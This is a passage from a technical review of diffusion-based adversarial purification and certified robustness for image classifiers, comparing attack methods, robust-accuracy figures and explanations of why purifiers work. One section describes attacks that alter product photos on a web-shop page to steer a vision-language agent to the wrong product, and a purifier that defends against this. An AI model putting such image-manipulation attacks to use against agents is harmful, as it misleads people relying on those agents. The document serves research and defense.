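Both teams apply the worst-of-10 rule at every step of the attack and count the image as lost at the first failure, so a 100-step attack gets up to 1,000 chances. An image that fails in 1% of purifications would almost certainly be lost under this rule. But an attacker who then submitted it ten times to the real system would have less than a 10% chance of succeeding even once, because the system makes fresh random draws each time. The worst-of-10 figures can therefore understate the defense's accuracy against an attacker with ten attempts.

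Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, avoid this problem by saving the attacked images and scoring them again with fresh draws, averaging the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications. When they ran DiffAttack and scored its images this way, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57%, well above the published 46.88%.

The table collects the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255.

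| Attack | Classifier | Images | Scoring rule | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients (Nie and colleagues) | WideResNet-28-10 | 512 | One purification | 70.64 |
| PGD, adjoint gradients (Lee and Kim) | WideResNet-28-10 | 512 | One purification | 74.38 |
| AutoAttack, surrogate gradients (Lee and Kim) | WideResNet-28-10 | 512 | One purification | 63.60 |
| PGD, surrogate gradients (Lee and Kim) | WideResNet-28-10 | 512 | One purification | 46.84 |
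| AutoAttack, full gradients (Kassis and colleagues) | WideResNet-28-10 | 256 | One purification | 48.05 |
| PGD, full gradients (Du and colleagues) | WideResNet-28-10 | 510 | One purification | 43.53 |
| PGD, full gradients (Du and colleagues) | WideResNet-28-10 | 510 | Average of 50 | 41.76 |
| PGD, flawed gradients (Wang and colleagues) | WideResNet-70-16 | 512 | Worst of 10 | 31.05 |
| DiffHammer, flawed gradients (Wang and colleagues) | WideResNet-70-16 | 512 | Worst of 10 | 22.66 |
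| AutoAttack, full gradients (Kassis and colleagues) | WideResNet-70-16 | 256 | Worst of 10 | 17.19 |
| AutoAttack, full gradients (Kassis and colleagues) | WideResNet-70-16 | 256 | Majority of 10 | 39.45 |
| AutoAttack, full gradients (Kassis and colleagues) | WideResNet-70-16 | 256 | Majority of 128 | 47.72 |

With one purification and WideResNet-28-10, three teams using surrogate or full gradients got between 43% and 49%. With 256 images, sampling error alone is about three points, so these results agree well. The fall from 46.84% to 17.19% is a different matter, since it comes with a new classifier and a much harsher scoring rule. The fairest comparison for 17.19% is the 31.05% in the same column of classifiers, also scored by the worst of ten. (Kassis and colleagues' own table has this figure and the corresponding one for GDMP, 36.91%, the wrong way round.)

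In Du and colleagues' tests, averaging over 50 purifications raised DiffPure's accuracy under BPDA from 80.39% to 86.08% but hardly changed it under full-gradient PGD. Averaging corrects many images that are misclassified in only a minority of purifications, so the full-gradient attack evidently finds images that are misclassified in most of them.

Du and colleagues also attacked a purifier that takes 1,500 small random steps and belongs to an older family, energy-based models. Hill had helped to design the original purifier. A retrained version kept 49.80% accuracy under BPDA but only 6.08% under an attack using full gradients.

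MimicDiffusion is an even clearer example of missing gradients. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, so an attacker can affect the output only through the guidance. Its reported accuracy was 92.67%, but Kassis and colleagues found that the original evaluation had not computed meaningful gradients through the guidance. With those gradients restored, accuracy was 2.73% when a single failure among 128 purifications counted against the defense, and 25.78% by majority vote, which is a fairer comparison with the original result.

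### Do special attack objectives help?

DiffAttack adds an objective for the intermediate images. DiffHammer is based on the idea that some purifications of an image share a weakness while others would need different perturbations, so their gradients partly cancel when averaged. It estimates which purifications share the weakness and gives their gradients more weight.

Kassis and colleagues argue that neither addition is needed once the gradients are computed correctly. They support this with a theorem that an ordinary full-gradient attack already steers the diffusion model towards outputs that the classifier gets wrong, by changing only the input and leaving the model's weights fixed. The proof shows that the averaged gradient points towards higher expected error, but not that following it leads to the most damaging perturbation. Experiments are needed to determine whether another objective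 would do better.

They ran all three attacks with corrected gradients on CIFAR-10, using ten purifications and 256 images:

| Attack | DiffPure, worst of 10 (%) | DiffPure, majority (%) | GDMP, worst of 10 (%) | GDMP, majority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AutoAttack | 17.19 | 39.45 | 7.03 | 16.80 |
| DiffAttack | 15.63 | 39.45 | 3.91 | 14.45 |
| DiffHammer | 10.16 | 38.28 | 7.81 | 25.39 |

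Under majority vote, the special objectives improve the attack little or not at all, and DiffHammer does clearly worse against GDMP. On ImageNet with the DeiT-S classifier, DiffAttack was also weaker than the standard attack, leaving DiffPure at 42.21% instead of 32.81%. Kassis and colleagues attribute the differences in the worst-of-10 columns to random variation. This explanation is less convincing for DiffHammer against DiffPure, where the gap is 18 images out of 256, or more than two standard errors. DiffHammer concentrates on the purifications that share a weakness, which may well help an attacker who needs only one success.

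### An attack that survives the vote

Majority voting takes little extra time because a graphics card can purify several copies at once. On CIFAR-10, purifying ten copies took 6.54 seconds, compared with 5.29 for one. Voting also raised DiffPure's clean accuracy by two points. But Kassis and colleagues built a low-frequency attack that defeats voting. Most attacks change each pixel separately, and the purifier's noise hides much of that detail. This attack passes its changes through learned filters that spread them smoothly over neighbouring pixels, so they are more likely to survive purification.

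This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.13% for DiffPure and 0.39% for GDMP, with a majority vote over 128 purifications. These figures are not comparable with the 47.72% in the table, because the attack is not restricted to the 8/255 bound. It instead limits the change in LPIPS, a perceptual score that compares images through the features a neural network extracts from them. The attack also reduced an adversarially trained classifier to 0.78%, so the results are not a reason to prefer adversarial training, but they weaken the case for DiffPure as a defense against unforeseen attacks.

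### Compared with adversarial training

On CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 bound, adversarial training defends better than purification. In Lee and Kim's tests, the best large adversarially trained classifier, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra data, kept 69.97% accuracy under PGD and 66.56% under AutoAttack. DiffPure with a classifier of the same size kept 51.13% under PGD. The adversarially trained classifiers they tested date from 2020 to 2022, and Li and colleagues later included a stronger one in their comparison. An adversarially trained classifier normally gives the same answer each time, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an image.

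Under the l2 bound of 0.5, DiffPure and adversarial training performed about equally. Using the lower score for each defense, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 79.45%, and the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 reached 78.80%. Lee and Kim also found little difference on ImageNet at 4/255, where DiffPure with a ResNet-50 reached 38.71% and the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 39.11%. But their ImageNet attack used only 20 steps and a very short surrogate. Du and colleagues used full gradients and 50 steps and reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22%, although they tested only 100 images.

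Putting a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not help either. The classifier kept 69.03% accuracy by itself, 58.24% with the purifier at t* = 0.1, and 52.97% at t* = 0.2. This may be because purification slightly alters every image, and the classifier was trained on unpurified ones.

### Attackers who don't know the purifier

Keeping the purifier secret offers little protection if an attacker guesses that some purifier is present and develops the attack on a public one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) designed perturbations against one diffusion purifier and tried them on others. The attack had no access to the target purifiers, although the classifier behind them was the same. At a bound of only 4/255, it succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. That average includes simple filters and image compression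 as well as diffusion purifiers, so it doesn't give the success rate for diffusion purifiers alone.

A new use of purifiers is to protect AI agents that act on what they see on a screen. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text. The agent had to choose a requested product from five on a web-shop page, and the attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product to make the agent pick it. The changes could be as large as 64/255, which is visible, and some were designed to survive the compression and resizing that websites apply.

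A diffusion purifier called DC, run in a fast version with four network evaluations, kept 85.0% accuracy on 60 attacked pages. Alternatives that need little compute, such as JPEG compression, kept at most 40.0% at settings that did no more harm than DC on clean pages. Heavier JPEG compression kept 68.3%, but it lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points, compared with 3.0 for DC. Shrinking the image to 256 × 256 pixels before purifying it, as existing purifiers do, lowered the agent's accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points, compared with 4.0 points when the image was purified in tiles at its original size.

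For the 85.0% result, the attackers knew the agent's model but not that a purifier was in use. Under similar conditions, GDMP had kept about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Lee and Kim reduced this to 24.06% by attacking through the purifier. Lin and colleagues cite a comparable reversal for agents, in which JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but optimizing the attack through the compression raised it to 53.3%.

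Lin and colleagues' protocol therefore also includes an adaptive attack. The attack takes 60 steps through the defense, or 180 in a further check, and uses BPDA for any operation that has no usable derivative. They treat accuracy under this attack as an upper limit on robustness. How close that limit is to the true robustness depends on the attack's gradients. BPDA is reasonable for an operation such as JPEG's rounding, but if it replaced the denoising, the test would probably be as weak as it was against DiffPure. An attack that averaged only two random draws per step would also follow a very noisy gradient, since DiffPure's gradient was still becoming steadier at several dozen draws.

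## Experiments on the cause, and proved guarantees

A diffusion purifier could protect a classifier by removing the perturbation, or merely by being unpredictable, because the attacker doesn't know which random draws it will make at test time. Two research teams distinguished between these explanations by eliminating the unpredictability.

### Giving the attacker the random draws

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier would use, which makes the purifier deterministic from the attacker's side. In practice, an attacker could get these numbers by learning the seed of the random number generator.

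The purifier used DiffPure's method at t* = 0.1, with a smaller diffusion network. Liu and colleagues attacked it with 20 steps of PGD on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images at the usual perturbation bound.

| Random draws the attacker knows | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (average over 10 draws per step) | 47.27 |
| Noise added to the incoming image | 45.41 |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.25 |
| Both | 16.80 |

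The purifier adds the same amount of noise in every row, but accuracy fell by almost two thirds when the attacker knew the noise values. If the noise worked by drowning out the perturbation, it should still have worked in that case. A version with a deterministic reverse process lost nearly all its robustness once the attacker knew the noise added at the start. Liu and colleagues conclude that randomness is the main source of robustness and that the purifier itself can be poor at removing perturbations.

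Randomness matters somewhat less than the table suggests, because the attack in the first row was not at full strength. A stronger attack, with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, reduced accuracy with unknown draws to 41.02%.

Liu and colleagues also found that the classifier's error rises steeply along the attack direction that works best for the actual random draws, but only gently along the averaged direction that EOT follows. An adversarially trained classifier has no such steep directions nearby. The purifier leaves these directions in place, but they change from one run to the next.

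Training can make a diffusion model better at removing adversarial perturbations. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion model on perturbations that mislead the classifier, accuracy under the stronger attack rose from 41.02% to 46.19%. The fine-tuned model also did better against an attacker who knew all the random draws, so the gain did not depend on randomness alone.

### Farther from the original, but closer together

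Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moves an attacked image further from the clean one. On CIFAR-10, the l2 distance to the clean image rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. Visual similarity, measured on a scale where identical images score 1, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. Distances also grew on ImageNet, under other attacks, and when the perturbation was only random noise.

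As a group, the purified images resembled clean images more than the attacked images did. But this resemblance did not consistently correlate with robustness across purifiers and diffusion times, so it can't explain the protection either.

Liu and Wei then made a cloud of copies around a clean image by changing each colour value at random by up to 8/255. The cloud had a radius of about 1.00. After purification, the radius grew to 3.28 when the purifier made fresh random draws for every copy, but shrank to 0.24 when it used the same draws for all of them. Each set of draws moves the whole cloud to a new place and shrinks it. The draws accounted for about 170 times as much of the variation in the output as the changes to the input did.

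To measure the packing, write f_ξ for the purifier with a fixed set of draws ξ, x₀ for the clean image and η for the perturbation. The compression rate is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\lVert f_\xi(x_0+\eta) - f_\xi(x_0) \rVert}{\lVert \eta \rVert}$$

At a rate of 0.24, purification shortens a perturbation to about a quarter of its original length before it reaches the classifier. The defense works if the classifier is right about the purified clean image and the shortened perturbation is too small to change its answer. As the diffusion time t* rose from 0.01 to 0.15, the average rate fell from 0.55 to 0.20, and accuracy against an attacker who knew the random draws rose from 0.1% to 35.3%.

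Liu and Wei also used the compression rate to predict robustness without attacking the purifier. They measured how large a perturbation the classifier alone could withstand and combined this with the rate. At t* = 0.1, they predicted 26.0% accuracy for the standard purifier and measured 23.7%. For a deterministic reverse process, they predicted 10.6% and measured 10.9%. Their prediction was less accurate for a version that skipped the initial noise and only denoised (40.9% predicted, 34.9% measured). This version was still the most robust of the three, so most of the compression comes from denoising.

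Denoising shrinks perturbations because the score points towards probable images from all sides. If images followed a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s along some direction, a step of size h along the score would multiply a perturbation in that direction by 1 − h/s². With h = 0.01, the perturbation loses 1% per step if s = 1, but 25% if s = 0.2. After ten steps, 90% of it remains if s = 1, but only 6% if s = 0.2.

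A purifier thus suppresses changes that are rare in real photographs and keeps those that resemble ordinary differences between photographs. This fits the success of the low-frequency attack on DiffPure, since the attack's smooth changes are more like natural ones. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang and colleagues likewise found that purifiers mostly smooth a perturbation and seldom restore the original response.

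### Does randomness count as protection?

Liu and Wei divide measured robustness into two parts. The genuine part, which was 23.7% on CIFAR-10, remains when the attack and the test use the same random draws. They attribute the rest to gradient masking that EOT can't remove. EOT optimizes a perturbation to do harm on average across draws, but the test purifies the image with one particular set. The EOT perturbations had a correlation of only 0.17 with those optimized for the actual draws.

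The apparent size of the masked part depends on the attack. Liu and Wei compare 23.7% accuracy with 71.9% under plain PGD, but EOT had already lowered the 71.9% to 59.3%, and full-gradient attacks on DiffPure leave less than 50%. Compared with that last figure, 23.7% implies that roughly half the measured accuracy is genuine. Their ImageNet figures, 63.7% with unknown draws and 29.5% with fixed ones, both use BPDA. Since BPDA is weak against diffusion purifiers, even 29.5% is probably too high.

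Liu and colleagues argue that randomness does protect. They let an attacker average gradients over 128 known sets of random draws, and the resulting perturbation did much less damage than one made for a single set. They take this as evidence that no single perturbation works for all draws. But the test used only one gradient step, and a longer search might find one. Liu and colleagues also suggest making the gradients more variable so that EOT works less well, which Liu and Wei would presumably count as more masking. Nguyen and colleagues say the extra noise in NADD is instead meant to dilute the perturbation, and that their gains do not rely on obfuscated gradients. A test with fixed draws would help check this.

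Part of the dispute disappears once the attacker's knowledge is clear. Let L(δ, ξ) be 1 if perturbation δ fools the system under draws ξ, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\max_\delta \, \mathbb{E}_\xi\, L(\delta,\xi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\xi \, \max_\delta L(\delta,\xi)$$

The left side is the best possible success rate for an attacker who must choose δ before the draws, and the right side is the rate for one who knows the draws. The two can differ even with perfect gradients. Suppose a purifier has ten equally likely sets of draws, each vulnerable to a different perturbation. An attacker who knows the draws always succeeds, while one who doesn't succeeds one time in ten. Gradient masking therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, although current attacks may still be missing perturbations that work across many draws.

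Randomness protects less when the attacker can try again. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness in defenses whenever possible, partly for this reason. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already proposed fixing the random draws, but as a way to check the attack, which is probably faulty if it still fails.

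### Realistic reconstructions without random draws

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied purifiers that use no randomness. These are neural image compressors, which store an image in a compact form and rebuild it with some loss of detail. All are trained to keep the result close to the original, and some are also trained to make it look like a natural photograph by filling in plausible texture. One compressor, CRDR, has an adjustable setting for this realism.

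On ImageNet, at a perturbation bound of 4/255, the strongest of several ten-step attacks reduced CRDR's accuracy to 16.30% at low realism and 34.50% at high realism. Some of this difference comes from accuracy on clean images, which was 46.02% at low realism and 61.72% at high realism. But the attack also caused a smaller share of correctly classified images to be misclassified at high realism, about 44% compared with 65% at low realism.

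Räber and colleagues give several reasons to think that gradient masking does not explain the difference. The compressors are deterministic, so their gradients contain no random variation. At a bound of 16/255, 400 steps of PGD reduced realistic CRDR to 1.30%, which shows that its gradients lead to adversarial examples. An older compressor, Hyperprior, kept 77.84% under the same attack, but its gradients were useless. Replacing them with random numbers hardly changed the result, and an attack with a substitute network's gradients reduced Hyperprior to 0.98% even at 4/255. The same substitution weakened the attack on realistic CRDR. The classifier's error also varied no more erratically around an image at high realism than at low realism.

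It did vary about six times as much as without a compressor, so both settings may mask gradients to some extent. The ten-step attack was also too short. In a test on 5,000 images at 4/255, increasing PGD from 10 to 400 steps lowered accuracy from 36.10% to 19.22% with realistic CRDR and from 16.24% to 7.68% with the low-realism version. When Räber and colleagues placed realistic CRDR in front of eleven already robust classifiers, accuracy fell every time.

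Realism still helped under the longer attack, which is evidence that some protection does not depend on randomness. This is harder to reconcile with Liu and Wei's finding that resemblance to clean images does not predict robustness. But Räber and colleagues varied realism within one compressor, whereas Liu and Wei compared purifiers that also differed in how much they compress. Realism may help mainly by producing images that the classifier can classify correctly.

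### Turning noise into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing uses randomness in a way that permits a proof. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning label has probability p, no perturbation with an l2 length below R can change the answer:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

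Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is about 0.58. (A slightly stronger version also uses the probability of the runner-up.)

The proof works because a short perturbation moves the cloud of noisy copies only a little. The old and new clouds overlap, so no classifier can label them completely differently. After a perturbation of length r, the winning label has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower this probability from 99% to 63% at worst, which is still a majority.

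Attack tests give only an upper limit on robustness, while a certificate gives a lower limit that holds for every attack within the radius, including ones not yet invented. Gradient masking can't inflate the certificate because it doesn't depend on gradients. But the certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, so it doesn't cover DiffPure's single purification. It also assumes that the attacker chooses the perturbation without knowing the noise.

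Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so a denoiser has to clean each copy first. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an off-the-shelf diffusion model for this. They picked the diffusion time at which the model expects the chosen amount of noise:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

The model works on colour values from −1 to 1, so they halved the resulting radius to express it on the usual scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, DiffPure's t* = 0.1 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.17, which is below the lowest of the three noise levels they used (0.25, 0.5 and 1.0).

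Carlini and colleagues denoised each copy in a single step. This gives a blurry but mostly faithful image, whereas many random steps produce sharp details that may belong to a different object. The added randomness seems to be the problem, since a deterministic sampler with 35 network evaluations did better than a single step. At σ = 1.0, one classifier recognized 53.8% of images denoised with this sampler, compared with 35.8% of images denoised in one step.

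### What the certificates cover and cost

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the method estimates a lower limit for it from random samples. Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10. Even if every sample gives the same label, the lower limit for p is 0.99993 with an allowed error of 0.1%, so the radius can't exceed 0.95 when σ = 0.25.

A certified radius of 0.58 is too small to cover the bound used in most attack tests. An attacker who changes all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image by √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The certificate guarantees protection only against changes of up to about 2.7/255 per value. On ImageNet, changing every value by 4/255 moves an image of the usual size by about 6.1. More noise allows larger radii but obscures more of the image. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 88.1%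 at σ = 0.25 to 49.5% at σ = 1.0.

In 2022, "(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!" reported 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous record. At a radius of 3.0, its certified accuracy was 13.1%, below the 23.4% of the best earlier method.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the lost accuracy to errors in the denoiser's estimate of the noise. After one-step denoising, the image equals the clean image plus σ times this error, with σ in the model's colour scale. The classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on, a problem called covariate shift. The paper's remedy is to search for noise that makes the denoised image especially hard to classify, and to train the classifier on the resulting denoised images.

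The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at several l2 radii, using the best noise level for each entry.

| Data | System | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and colleagues, off-the-shelf classifier | 76.7 | 63.0 | 32.1 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned classifier | 79.3 | 65.5 | 35.5 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6 | 62.8 | 46.6 | – | – |
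| ImageNet | Carlini and colleagues, off-the-shelf classifier | – | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| ImageNet | Hedayatnia and colleagues | – | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

The classifiers differ, and Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was also trained on a much larger image collection. With the same classifier, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0 was 42.8% after fine-tuning on ordinary random noise and 46.6% after the new training. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so each image accounts for one percentage point of their ImageNet results.

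Purification also harms performance on clean images in tasks other than classification. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) put a one-step diffusion denoiser in front of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. Heavy noise lowered performance on clean images by 14% to 33% in classification, segmentation and image retrieval, and increased depth estimation error by up to 57%. Light noise did almost no harm to clean images, but one attack still reduced classification accuracy to 2.2%. Heavy noise stopped all the attacks tested, although these used just one random draw per step. These results come from attacks on single denoised images, so they are not certified.

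The other main drawback is the number of samples required. Carlini and colleagues' system processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 copies a second on one graphics card, so certifying one image took about two minutes. *LipNeXt* (2026), which favors certificates that need no sampling, notes that most tests have been limited to at most 1,000 images because sampling takes so much computation. It also objects to the small chance of a false certificate, usually below 0.1%, because reducing that chance takes still more samples.

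*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends certificates to guided denoising over many steps. It uses tools from differential privacy, which limit how much a noisy computation can depend on its input. To shorten the running time, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a formula for the distribution of the classifier's outputs. The formula is approximate, so the strength of the guarantee depends on its accuracy.
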